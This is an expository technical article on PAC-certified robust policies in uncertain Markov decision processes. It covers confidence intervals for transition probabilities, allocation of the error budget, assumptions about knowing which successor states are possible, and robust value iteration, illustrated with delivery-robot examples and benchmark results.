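# PAC guarantees for robust policies learned online in uncertain Markov decision processes

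## What the certificate promises and how the learning loop works

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world partly ruled by chance. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the model to the operations research of the late 1940s and 1950s, where it was used for problems such as managing inventory. It is now also standard in reinforcement learning and in the formal verification of probabilistic systems. Well-known algorithms can compute an optimal policy, the best way to act in an MDP, if they are given the exact probability of every outcome. Usually these probabilities have to be estimated from a finite record of past runs, so they carry statistical error. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* that optimal policies are highly sensitive to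 small changes in the transition probabilities.

In robust learning, the agent keeps every model that is plausible given the data, rather than a single estimate. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across these models and reports that worst-case performance as a certificate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's true performance is at least as good as the certificate, where δ is a small allowed probability of error, such as 0.05. Petrik and Russell (2019) note in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that a low certificate is still useful, because the people in charge learn before deployment that the policy may perform poorly and can gather more data or keep the policy they already have.

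These guarantees are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The "probably" is unavoidable. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, give the example of a die that shows the same face in a million rolls, which could still be a fair die with extremely unlucky rolls.

### The model, with two routes as an example

An MDP has a finite set of states with a start state $s_0$, a finite set of actions, and a transition function $P$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A trajectory is one recorded run, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_n$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns one action $\pi(s)$ to each state, but a policy may also randomise or take the past into account.

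The value $V^{\pi}_{P}$ measures how well policy $\pi$ does, on average, when the transition function is $P$. Two kinds of value recur in this literature. A reachability value is the probability of ever arriving in a set $G$ of goal states:

$$V^{\pi}_{P} = \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{P}[\text{the run reaches } G].$$

An expected-reward value adds up payments $r$ collected along the way, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later payments count for less:

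$$V^{\pi}_{P} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{P}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Both are averages over chance, so a certificate on the value also bounds an average. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018) stress in *Policy Certificates* that in a random environment one cannot in general predict the total reward of the next run, only its expectation.

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between two routes. Route A succeeds with probability 0.90 and route B with probability 0.80. The corresponding MDP has a start state, two actions ("take A" and "take B"), and two final states ("delivered" and "failed"). The success probabilities are the reachability values of the two actions. The robot doesn't know these probabilities, but its runs so far give an interval of [0.43, 1] for A and [0.67, 0.97] for B. A's interval is wider because the robot has tried A less often.

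An uncertain MDP, or robust MDP, captures this state of knowledge. In place of a single transition function it has an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition functions that the data still allow. The robot's version is an interval MDP, in which each transition probability has a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $u$:

$$\mathcal{P} = \Big\{P : \ell(s,a,s') \le P(s,a,s') \le u(s,a,s'), \ \textstyle\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s') = 1\Big\}.$$

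Interval MDPs are rectangular, meaning that the uncertainty set is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{P}(s,a).$$

The worst case for route A then places no restriction on the worst case for route B. If one unknown quantity, such as the reliability of a radio link, affected both routes, fixing it for A would also fix it for B, and the set would no longer be rectangular. Rectangularity matters because the main results for ordinary MDPs have robust counterparts when it holds, as Iyengar (2002) proved in *Robust dynamic programming*.

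The robust policy $\hat\pi$ is the one with the best worst case, and its worst-case value $\hat v$ is the robust value:

$$\hat v = \max_{\pi} \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V^{\pi}_{P}, \qquad \hat\pi \text{ attains the maximum.}$$

For the robot, the worst-case probability of delivery is 0.43 with A and 0.67 with B, so the robust policy takes B and certifies 0.67. The certificate is correct, since B's true probability of delivery is 0.80, but A's is 0.10 higher. The policy chooses B because the data so far are consistent with A failing more often than it succeeds.

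### From runs to certificate, and round again

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes most methods in this area as a cycle of sampling, inferring and solving. One round, with a report to the user added, runs as follows.

1. **Sample.** The agent runs one or more trajectories in the real environment. It begins each one in the start state, chooses actions as it goes, and may reset to the start at any time.
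2. **Infer.** The agent counts how often each action in each state led to each successor and converts the counts into an uncertainty set, for instance by putting a confidence interval around every observed frequency.
3. **Solve.** The agent computes the robust policy $\hat\pi$ for that set, together with its worst-case value $\hat v$.
4. **Report.** The agent hands over $\hat\pi$ with the certificate $\hat v$. If the certificate is too low for the purpose, the agent returns to sampling and adds the new runs to the old ones.

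Counting transitions works because of the Markov property. Each time the agent takes a given action in a given state, the next state is drawn from the same distribution, regardless of what happened earlier in the run. A long trajectory therefore provides many small independent experiments.

Suilen and colleagues call their version of the loop "anytime" learning because the user can stop after any round and keep the latest robust policy with its worst-case value. It starts with an interval of nearly [0, 1] for every uncertain transition. The agent explores optimistically, as if the best case in the uncertainty set were true, and uses the pessimistic calculation only for the policy and value it reports. In the two-route example, the best case is 1 for route A and 0.97 for route B, so an optimistic explorer would send the robot down A to learn more while still recommending B for a delivery needed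 today.

### Why the certificate holds

We assume that the uncertainty set contains the true transition function $P^\circ$ with probability at least 1 − δ.

1. If $P^\circ \in \mathcal{P}$, then $V^{\pi}_{P^\circ} \ge \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V^{\pi}_{P}$ for every policy $\pi$, because the lowest value over a set cannot exceed the value at one of its members.
2. This applies to the robust policy in particular, so $V^{\hat\pi}_{P^\circ} \ge \hat v$ whenever $P^\circ \in \mathcal{P}$.
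3. Hence $\Pr[V^{\hat\pi}_{P^\circ} \ge \hat v] \ \ge\ \Pr[P^\circ \in \mathcal{P}] \ \ge\ 1 - \delta$.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) built their method for learning from an observation history on this reasoning, and Grand-Clément sets it as an exercise. The reasoning does not depend on rectangularity, intervals or the optimality of $\hat\pi$, so the same set certifies any other policy at that policy's own worst-case value. If the set is enlarged, the certificate remains true, but the certified value falls or stays the same.

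The guarantee has to hold for every policy because the agent chooses its policy after looking at the data, and then uses the same data to certify it. Dann and colleagues observe that many methods for evaluating a policy from recorded data assume that someone fixed the policy beforehand, and give little or no guarantee otherwise. Suppose route A truly succeeded only 0.40 of the time, but a lucky streak had put its interval at [0.75, 1]. The robot would switch to A and certify 0.75, which is false, even though B's interval is correct. So the intervals for all the routes have to be right at the same time, which is a stronger requirement than each being reliable on its own. Containment of the whole transition function ensures this, and Petrik and Russell accordingly state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the lower bound holds for all policies at once.

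Containment is still a stricter requirement than the certificate needs. If B's true success rate were 0.99, it would lie outside the interval [0.67, 0.97], but the certificate of 0.67 would be correct. Petrik and Russell argue that sets built as confidence regions are unnecessarily conservative for this reason, since they protect every policy and every value function when only the optimal robust ones matter. Their method fits the set to the value functions that could be optimal. This gives tighter bounds but requires a Bayesian model with a prior distribution over the unknown probabilities.

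The prior also changes what "with probability 1 − δ" means. Without a prior, the environment is fixed and the data are random. If many robots each repeated the whole experiment from scratch, at most a fraction δ of them would end up with a set that does not contain the true environment. This does not mean that the particular figure 0.67 has a 95% chance of being correct given this robot's data. A Bayesian analysis does support that kind of statement, but it requires defending the prior.

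All of this concerns a single uncertainty set, but the loop computes a new one in every round. Kueffner and colleagues show that allowing the full δ in each round can break the guarantee.

### What has to be true of the environment

The argument holds only if the set of transition functions contains the true dynamics. The true dynamics must therefore be a transition function themselves, which requires a few assumptions.

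The environment must stay fixed during learning. The usual confidence intervals treat the observations of one action in one state as independent draws from one distribution. If that distribution changes, the old counts no longer reflect the current transition probabilities.

The agent must also see which state it is in, since otherwise it cannot assign its observations to the right counts. Kueffner and colleagues say that none of the sample-infer-solve methods, including theirs, applies without full observability. For goals with no time limit, the partially observable problem is undecidable even when all the probabilities are known.

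The support of an action is the set of successor states it can lead to. Most of the work assumes that the agent knows the support and lacks only the probabilities, which is called the grey-box setting. Goals with no time limit are the reason for this assumption. For example, if a coin is tossed forever, the probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all and 0 if it has none. After a thousand tails, the interval for the chance of heads on a single toss still runs from 0 to some small positive number. The bounds on the probability of eventually getting heads are therefore still 0 and 1, and more tails won't narrow them. Discounted rewards and goals with a deadline are less sensitive to an unknown support, because one can bound how much the distant future contributes.

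A known lower bound on every non-zero transition probability can replace the list of successors. With this bound, an agent that has sampled enough can be confident that it has not missed a successor. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, treated both cases and obtained reasonably precise results within minutes for many models. They report that earlier methods with PAC guarantees needed longer than the age of the universe to run on systems with a handful of states.

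How much the support matters depends on what the user wants to know. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, point out that for plain reachability the robust calculation works with intervals that include 0, so it still gives a sound lower bound. In the coin example that lower bound is 0, which is correct if heads cannot occur, but the upper bound stops improving.

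The number of states must also be finite. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this restriction by bounding performance from observed runs without building a model. In its experiments, interval-MDP bounds became much more conservative in a larger grid world.

### Two promises under one name

The term PAC comes from Leslie Valiant's work on classification, and Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, credits Strehl, Li and Littman with extending it to MDPs. For MDPs, it usually means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. Schnitzer and colleagues use the term for the guarantee proved above, that the policy achieves at least $\hat v$. In statistical model checking, the branch of verification that works from sampled runs, PAC often means that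 a reported number is within ε of the optimal value.

A guarantee that a policy earns at least $\hat v$ is different from a guarantee that it is within ε of optimal. The robot's certificate of 0.67 shows that route B is good enough for a customer who demands 0.60, but not whether a better route exists. A policy proven to be within 0.05 of optimal would still fail that customer if the optimum were 0.30. Dann and colleagues use "return certificate" for a bound on what the policy earns and "optimality certificate" for a bound on how far it may fall short of the best, and they require an algorithm to issue both before every episode. Classical PAC results for reinforcement learning guarantee success after a number of episodes that depends on ε and δ, but give the user no information about the policy in use before then.

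The same uncertainty set can support both promises if the agent also computes the best case. Let

$$U = \max_{\pi} \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V^{\pi}_{P}$$

and let $V^{*}$ be the value of the truly optimal policy. If the set contains the true transition function, then

$$\hat v \ \le\ V^{\hat\pi}_{P^\circ} \ \le\ V^{*} \ \le\ U.$$

The robust policy's value and the reported number $\hat v$ are therefore both within $U - \hat v$ of the optimal value, which is why sampling usually continues until $U - \hat v$ drops below ε. For the two routes, $U = 1$ because A might be perfect, and $\hat v = 0.67$. B is therefore guaranteed to be at most 0.33 worse than the best route, though the real difference is 0.10.

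More data also affects the promises differently. Suppose the robot drives only route B from now on. B's interval narrows towards 0.80, and the certificate rises towards 0.80, the highest value a true certificate for B can have. But A's upper bound stays at 1, so the guaranteed distance from the optimum can't fall below 0.20 unless the robot also drives A.

### Ignorance that data remove, and variation that they do not

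The width of the robot's intervals reflects how little it knows about how often each route succeeds. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and each run on a route reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance in the process itself, which remains even when every probability is known. A robot that knows route A succeeds with probability 0.90 will still fail on about one run in ten. The value already averages over aleatoric uncertainty, while the uncertainty set accounts for epistemic uncertainty. With enough data on every relevant action, the set shrinks towards a single MDP and the robust policy approaches the ordinary optimal one.

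An uncertainty set can also represent differences between the environment where the agent learns and the one where it is deployed, which more data will not shrink. Suilen and colleagues distinguish their own work, where the uncertain MDP is only an intermediate step toward learning an ordinary MDP, from robust reinforcement learning, where the goal may be to learn an uncertain MDP. Suppose route A succeeds 0.95 of the time on dry days and 0.70 on wet ones, with one day in five wet, while route B succeeds 0.80 of the time in any weather. If a robot records its runs without noting the weather, its interval for A will tighten around the average, 0.90, and it will eventually certify a success probability close to that. On a wet day, A still succeeds only 0.70 of the time, so B would have been the better route.

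## From transition counts to an uncertainty set

The infer step of the loop starts from transition counts. For a given state and action, let $n$ be the number of times the agent has tried the action there, and $k$ the number of tries that led to a particular successor. The observed frequency $\hat p = k/n$ estimates the true transition probability $p$, and the agent needs an interval around $\hat p$ that contains $p$ with high probability.

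A fixed-time interval is valid at one sample size $n$, which the agent sets before looking at the data. Setting the number of runs is not enough to fix $n$, because the outcomes of earlier transitions affect how often a run visits a state. An agent that learns from trajectories can instead choose $n$ for each state-action pair beforehand, use only the first $n$ samples of that pair, and keep the interval [0, 1] for any pair with fewer than $n$ samples.

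### Intervals for a single transition

Each try either leads to the successor or does not, so estimating $p$ is like estimating the bias of a coin. If α is the error probability allowed for this one interval, the interval must contain $p$ with probability at least 1 − α for every possible value of $p$. Some textbook intervals do not meet this requirement. One example is the Wald interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $z$ is a quantile of the normal distribution. After ten successes in ten tries, it shrinks to the single point 1. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) report in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that many tools use unsound methods like this one and give wrong results more often than their stated error probabilities allow.

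The usual sound choice in verification is Hoeffding's inequality. It bounds the chance that $\hat p$ misses $p$ by $c$ or more in a given direction by $e^{-2nc^2}$. Setting this equal to α/2 for each direction gives the interval

$$\hat p \pm c, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. This is where the delivery robot's intervals came from. The robot allows a total error of δ = 0.05 and gives half of it, α = 0.025, to each route. Route A succeeded in 9 of 10 tries, so $c = \sqrt{\ln 80 / 20} \approx 0.47$ and the interval is [0.43, 1]. Route B succeeded in 82 of 100, so $c = \sqrt{\ln 80/200} \approx 0.15$ and the interval is [0.67, 0.97].

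Hoeffding's half-width is the same for every $\hat p$, although the frequency of a rare event fluctuates much less than that of a fair coin. The empirical Bernstein interval takes this into account through the sample variance $\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\hat p(1-\hat p)$. In the form that Kueffner and colleagues use, it is

$$\hat p \pm \left(\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2 \ln(3/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(3/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}\right).$$

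The first term is small when $\hat p$ is close to 0 or 1. The second accounts for the error in estimating the variance, and it is the larger of the two when $n$ is small.

Both formulas also work for other bounded quantities. The Clopper–Pearson interval is specific to coins and uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end $\ell$ is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or more successes would have probability exactly α/2, and its upper end $u$ is the value at which $k$ or fewer would:

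$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\ell) \ge k] = \alpha/2, \qquad \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,u) \le k] = \alpha/2.$$

If $k = 0$ the lower end is 0, and if $k = n$ the upper end is 1. Statistical libraries compute the ends as quantiles of a Beta distribution. With α = 0.025, the three methods give these intervals:

| Data | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A: 9 of 10 | [0.43, 1] | [0, 1] | [0.51, 0.999] |
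| Route B: 82 of 100 | [0.67, 0.97] | [0.59, 1] | [0.72, 0.90] |
| A rare outcome: 100 of 10,000 | [0, 0.025] | [0.0058, 0.0142] | [0.0079, 0.0125] |

So the robot could have certified 0.72 rather than 0.67 for route B from the same hundred tries. Clopper–Pearson is never wider than Hoeffding, because it computes exactly the binomial tail that Hoeffding's inequality bounds from above. Empirical Bernstein is tighter than Hoeffding only when $\hat p$ is well away from 1/2 and there are many samples.

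The advantage of Clopper–Pearson over Hoeffding shrinks as α decreases. For large samples and $\hat p = 1/2$, the worst case for both, Hoeffding needs $2\ln(2/\alpha)/z^2$ times as many samples for the same interval width. This factor is 2.2 at α = 0.1 but only 1.3 at α = 0.0001, and the smaller value is closer to the α assigned to a single transition in a large model.

Meggendorfer and colleagues also recommend the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, which they list as sound and which is slightly narrower than Clopper–Pearson near 1/2. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three of these researchers, later classed it as unsound because its coverage is too low when α is small and $p$ is close to 0 or 1. For example, if $n$ = 1,000, α = 0.00005 and a successor has true probability 0.00001, a single occurrence raises the lower end of the Wilson interval to about 0.000014,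 above the true value. The successor occurs at least once in about 1% of batches, so the interval is wrong about 200 times as often as it should be. An agent that divides its total allowed error probability over a large model works with values of α this small, so Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice. Budde and colleagues also recommend it. They mention two sound methods whose intervals are shorter in a specific sense, one by Blyth, Still and Casella and one by Wang, but both require a great deal of computation.

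### Dividing the error budget

The certificate relies on all the intervals being right at once. By the union bound, if each of $m$ intervals is wrong with probability at most δ/$m$, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most δ, whether or not the errors are related. This is why the robot allowed each route's interval an error probability of 0.025. It needed only one interval per route because each route has two outcomes, so the interval for success determines the interval for failure.

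With Hoeffding intervals and an equal share for each of $m$ transitions, the half-width becomes

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose the agent has 1,000 samples of an action and allows a total error probability of 0.01. With a single transition to estimate, the half-width is about 0.051. With 1,000 transitions, each is allowed an error probability of only 0.00001, and the half-width rises to 0.078. The logarithm keeps the increase modest, but the agent needs about 2,300 samples of the action to get back to 0.051.

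Suilen and colleagues divide the error in this way, counting only transitions whose probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. The half-width formula in the published version of their paper contained an error, which they have since corrected. The number of transitions has to divide the error rate, inside the logarithm. If it divided the half-width instead, the intervals would get narrower as the model grew. In the example above, the half-width would be about 0.00005, while the observed frequency of heads for a fair coin typically differs from 1/2 by 0.016 after 1,000 tosses.

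The shares of δ need not be equal. Kueffner and colleagues first give every state-action pair the same share and then divide it equally among that pair's successors. Suppose δ = 0.05 and a model has 100 pairs with two successors each and one pair with fifty. Equal shares per transition give each transition an error probability of 0.0002. Equal shares per pair give about 0.00025 to each transition from a two-successor pair and about 0.00001 to each transition from the fifty-successor pair. Either division is sound if the agent fixes it before seeing the data and the shares add up to at most δ. An agent that recomputes its intervals as data arrive must also divide δ over time. If several transitions are known to share a parameter, the agent can pool their counts.

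### A ball around the whole distribution

Instead of estimating each transition separately, the agent can bound the error of the entire distribution over successors. Let $K$ be the number of successors of a state-action pair and α the pair's share of the error. An inequality that Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 shows that, with probability at least 1 − α, the true distribution lies in the L1 ball

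$$\Big\{P(s,a,\cdot) : \sum_{s'} \big|P(s,a,s') - \hat P(s,a,s')\big| \le \rho\Big\}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big((2^K-2)/\alpha\big)}{n}}.$$

The term $2^K - 2$ comes from another union bound. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of successors. There are $2^K - 2$ such sets, excluding the empty set and the full set, on which the distributions always agree. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of them gives the formula.

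Meggendorfer and colleagues show that with two successors the ball is the same as the Hoeffding interval. With more successors, which set is tighter depends on where the successors lead. For example, an action might have ten successors, each observed in a tenth of 1,000 tries, with α = 0.01. The ball allows at most ρ/2 ≈ 0.076 of probability to move in total, while ten Hoeffding intervals that share the same α allow each probability to move by 0.062. If five successors lead to certain success and five to certain failure, the action's worst-case probability of success is 0.42 with the ball but only 0.19 with the intervals, because the intervals allow the estimates for all five good successors to be too high at once. If only one successor leads to failure, the intervals give a slightly higher worst case, 0.84 against 0.82.

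Reinforcement learning algorithms such as MBIE and UCRL2 use the ball. Meggendorfer and colleagues prefer separate intervals, noting that the ball scales poorly with the number of successors and that one can rewrite a model so that every action has only two. With two successors, the ball has no advantage over Hoeffding intervals, and Clopper–Pearson intervals are better than both.

### Getting more from the same counts

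*What Are the Odds?*, by Meggendorfer and colleagues, looks for ways to tighten the result without collecting more data. The standard method, which it takes as its baseline, applies Hoeffding's inequality to every transition and divides the error budget equally among them. The paper switches to a better confidence interval and proposes several ways to use less of the error budget, most of which require the agent to know which successor states are possible.

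Some of these apply whatever the goal is. An action with one successor needs no estimate, and an action with two successors needs only one. This doesn't extend to three successors, because knowing two of the probabilities to within $c$ gives the third only to within $2c$. Samples from different state-action pairs are also independent, so with $D$ pairs the agent can let the estimates for each pair fail with probability $1-(1-\delta)^{1/D}$ rather than $\delta/D$. For the robot's two routes, this raises the allowed failure probability from 0.025 to 0.0253.

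Larger savings come from asking which probabilities affect the value at all:

- **States with an obvious value.** If the agent can reach the goal with certainty from a state, or cannot reach it at all, the shape of the transition graph reveals this and the probabilities there don't matter.
- **End components.** These are regions where the agent can stay for as long as it likes and get from any state to any other with probability 1. All states in such a region have the same best reachability value, so only the actions that leave it need estimates.
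- **Chains.** If a state has only one incoming transition, the agent can skip over it and estimate the probability of the two steps together, which saves one estimate.

The result for end components applies only to the best achievable value. The value of a particular policy may still depend on the transition probabilities inside an end component, so an agent that doesn't estimate them loses the guarantee that its uncertainty set covers every policy.

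The agent can treat any region without end components, of which chains are the simplest case, as a single step and estimate only where runs leave it. This requires at most one estimate for each combination of entrance, exit and assignment of actions inside the region, so it helps only if that number is smaller than the number of transitions inside. It can also be counterproductive if runs take extremely long to leave the region, because each run gives only one sample of the exit and the steps inside aren't used for estimation.

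Meggendorfer and colleagues tested these ideas on eight models from a standard benchmark suite, in several sizes, and on a Mars rover model. They first calculated how many samples suffice in the worst case to learn every transition probability to a given precision with δ = 0.1. The factors below compare the baseline's requirement with the improved one.

| Change to the baseline | Average factor | Largest factor |
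|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson instead of Hoeffding | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| One estimate for actions with two successors | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Independence between state-action pairs | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Merging chains | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All general improvements together | 1.75 | 3.09 |
| The same, but only for transitions that affect a given goal | 90.6 | 1,579 |

Collapsing end components helped only with the Mars rover, by a factor of up to 1.6, because the other models have no end components with more than one state. The average of 90.6 in the last row is largely due to one Pac-Man instance, which accounts for the 1,579. The median over the 26 instances is about 5. The combined figures use the Wilson interval, but Clopper–Pearson performed almost identically on its own, so switching to it should worsen them only slightly.

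A second experiment measured the effect on a reachability value. For each of nine problems, the researchers collected a fixed set of runs with randomly chosen actions and computed the baseline's interval for the value. They then found the smallest part of that data that gave the improved method an interval at least as narrow. In six of the problems, this was less than a tenth of the runs. The largest reduction was on a model of a network protocol, from 61,140 runs to 455. For two problems, the improved method still needed about half the runs.

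Some of these savings are less useful than they look because the baseline interval was so wide. In one wireless network model, the baseline used almost 2.5 million runs and still left an interval 0.91 wide. The improved method matched that with 179,046 runs, but an interval that wide tells us almost nothing about the value. The evidence is stronger where the baseline was already informative, as in the network protocol, whose interval was 0.04 wide. The extra analysis took little computing time, and total computing time fell in every case.

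### Knowing which successors are possible

Most of the savings above depend on knowing the support, meaning which transitions have non-zero probability. For goals with no time limit, the agent must know either the support or a lower bound on the non-zero probabilities to get any general guarantee on the precision of the value.

The coin tossed forever shows why. Suppose heads is impossible in one world, so the value is 0, and has a tiny probability η in another, so the value is 1. In $n$ tosses, the second world produces only tails with probability at least $1 - n\eta$, which is close to 1 for any $n$ if η is small enough. An agent that sees only tails must give the same answer in both worlds, and no number is within 0.4 of both 0 and 1.

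The same data are informative when the objective has a deadline. After 1,000 tosses that all land tails, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound with α = 0.05 on the chance of heads per toss is 0.0037, so the chance of getting heads within the next 100 tosses is at most 0.31. But if a robot must avoid collisions forever, a long record of safe steps is not enough by itself to certify any positive probability of staying safe.

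If the agent knows the support, it knows whether the coin can land heads, so it knows the value without a single toss. Ashok and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the agent knows only how many successors each action has. The agent must then see all of them before it can analyse the graph.

If the agent instead knows a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the non-zero probabilities, it can recover the support by a method that Kueffner and colleagues explain. The agent computes a lower bound on the probability of each successor it has seen. If it has missed a successor, the ones it has seen have a total probability of at most $1 - p_{\min}$. So once the computed bounds add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$, the agent has seen every successor, unless one of the bounds is wrong.

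The number of tosses the agent needs depends heavily on the choice of interval. Suppose $p_{\min}$ = 0.01 and the coin has always come up tails. To rule out heads with α = 0.05, the agent needs a lower bound above 0.99 for tails. The Clopper–Pearson bound exceeds 0.99 after 368 tosses, and the Hoeffding bound after 18,445.

Finding the support uses part of the error budget δ. Kueffner and colleagues suggest allocating, for example, half of δ to it and the rest to the value. If the agent doesn't know how many states there are, it can set aside δ/2 for the first thousand states, δ/4 for the next thousand, and so on, so the total never exceeds δ. It must still know which actions are available in each state it visits, since one overlooked action could change the value completely.

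Suilen and colleagues assume known support but also keep the lower end of every interval above a small positive floor, so that no transition can vanish from the model. They leave the choice of floor free, but the PAC guarantee for their Hoeffding intervals requires it to be smaller than every true transition probability. If the floor is 0.001 and a transition has probability 0.0001, the true model lies outside the uncertainty set however much data the agent collects.

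Which assumption is more realistic depends on the system. Kueffner and colleagues consider knowing $p_{\min}$ a slightly weaker assumption, since it is one number for the whole model rather than a list of successors for every action. In chemical reaction models, for instance, bounds on the reaction rates are usually available. But they also quote the opposite view from work by Bazille and colleagues: when the probabilities are error rates, an engineer may know exactly which faults can occur but not how rare the rarest one is.

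## Computing the robust policy and its guaranteed value

The solve step computes a policy and its guaranteed value from the uncertainty set. By definition, this requires comparing all policies, each under its own worst transition function. A model with 100 states and four actions per state has $4^{100}$ policies that assign one action to each state. Rectangularity makes the search manageable because it lets a solver find the worst case for each state and action separately.

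The solver must also never return a value above the policy's actual worst-case value, because the error budget δ covers unlucky data but not numerical error.

### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors. The robust version adds a minimum over the uncertainty set. For reachability, $V(s) = 1$ in every goal state, and elsewhere

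$$V(s) = \max_{a} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s').$$

For discounted rewards, $r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')$ replaces $V(s')$ inside the sum. The equation describes a game in which the agent picks an action and an imaginary opponent then picks the distribution over next states.

Robust value iteration solves the equation by starting with $V_0 = 1$ in the goal states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly substituting $V_k into the right-hand side to get $V_{k+1}$. Parker, Lacerda and Hawes (2023) work through an example in their lecture course *Model Uncertainty in Sequential Decision-Making*. A robot at location 1 can go east, which takes it to location 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it where it is. It can also go south, which leads to the goal with probability 0.39 to 0.41, to location 2 with probability 0.09 to 0.11, and otherwise to a dead end. From location 2,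 the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.46 to 0.54 and otherwise ends in a hazard.

| Iteration | Location 1 | Location 2 | Best action at location 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none yet |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | south |
| 2 | 0.436 | 0.46 | south |
| 3 | 0.4504 | 0.46 | east |
| 10 | 0.45998 | 0.46 | east |

South looks better at first because the benefit of going east takes longer to appear. An agent that stopped after two iterations would go south with a certificate of 0.436, which is correct but lower than the 0.46 it could have guaranteed.

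The opponent in this game may pick a new distribution each time the agent returns to a state, although the real environment is fixed. Iyengar showed that this freedom doesn't change the robust value when the set is rectangular and the policies don't use memory. It can matter for goals that require memory. Suppose an action reaches the goal with a probability $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6, otherwise leaves the robot in place, and the robot must arrive after exactly two steps. The robot must fail once and then succeed, which has probability $p(1-p)$, or at least 0.24 for any fixed $p$. Value iteration lets $p$ change between the steps and guarantees only 0.16. In Parker and colleagues' version of this example, value iteration therefore selects a different action with a guarantee of 0.20. That guarantee is valid, but the policy is not the best one for a fixed environment.

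### Finding the worst distribution

Each update requires the inner minimum for every state and action. With intervals, the solver can find it by sorting. Suppose an action has three possible successors with these current values:

| Successor | Current value | Interval | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | [0.5, 0.8] | 0.5 |
| Middling | 0.5 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.2 |
| Bad | 0 | [0.05, 0.3] | 0.3 |

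1. Give every successor its lower bound. This uses 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.65 of the probability and leaves 0.35 to distribute.
2. Start with the lowest value. The bad successor can take another 0.25 before it reaches its upper bound of 0.3, which leaves 0.10.
3. Go on to the next lowest value. The middling successor takes the remaining 0.10 and ends at 0.2.
4. The good successor keeps its lower bound of 0.5.

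The worst-case value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6. No other distribution in the set gives a lower value, because any further change would move probability from a lower-valued successor to a higher-valued one. Sorting the successors in the opposite order gives the best-case distribution, (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), with a value of 0.875. The solver uses this best case to compute the upper bound $U$ on the value any policy could achieve.

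The solver has to sort again whenever the order of the values changes between iterations. In the robot example, it found the worst distribution for going south at iteration 1, when location 2 still had value 0, and again at iteration 2, when location 2's value had risen to 0.46.

For an L1 ball of radius ρ, the solver moves ρ/2 of the probability to the lowest-valued successor, taking it from the highest-valued ones first. If the observed frequencies are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and ρ = 0.2, the worst distribution is again (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

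Other shapes require general optimisation methods:

| Set for one state and action | Method | Cost with $K$ successors |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Sort and fill from the lowest value | About $K \log K$ steps |
| L1 ball | Sort and shift probability | About $K \log K$ steps |
| Polytope given by linear inequalities | Linear program | Polynomial |
| Polytope given by its corners | Try every corner | Proportional to the number of corners |
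| Ellipsoid | Second-order cone program | Polynomial |

A second-order cone program is an optimisation problem that allows constraints on Euclidean length as well as linear ones. For a Euclidean ball of radius $\rho$ around the observed frequencies $\hat p$, the minimum expected value is $\hat p \cdot v - \rho\,\lVert v - \bar v\rVert_2$, where $v$ lists the successor values and $\bar v$ is their unweighted average, as long as the distribution that attains this minimum has no negative entries.

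A polynomial-time calculation can still be slow, since the solver repeats it for every action in every iteration. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) gives specialised methods for weighted L1 balls, with running time that grows only slightly faster than that of an ordinary update. In the paper's experiments, these methods were many orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration with a linear programming solver.

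Interval uncertainty sets can have too many corners to list efficiently. An action with twenty equally likely successors and equal error margins has 184,756 corners, whereas the sorting method only sorts twenty numbers.

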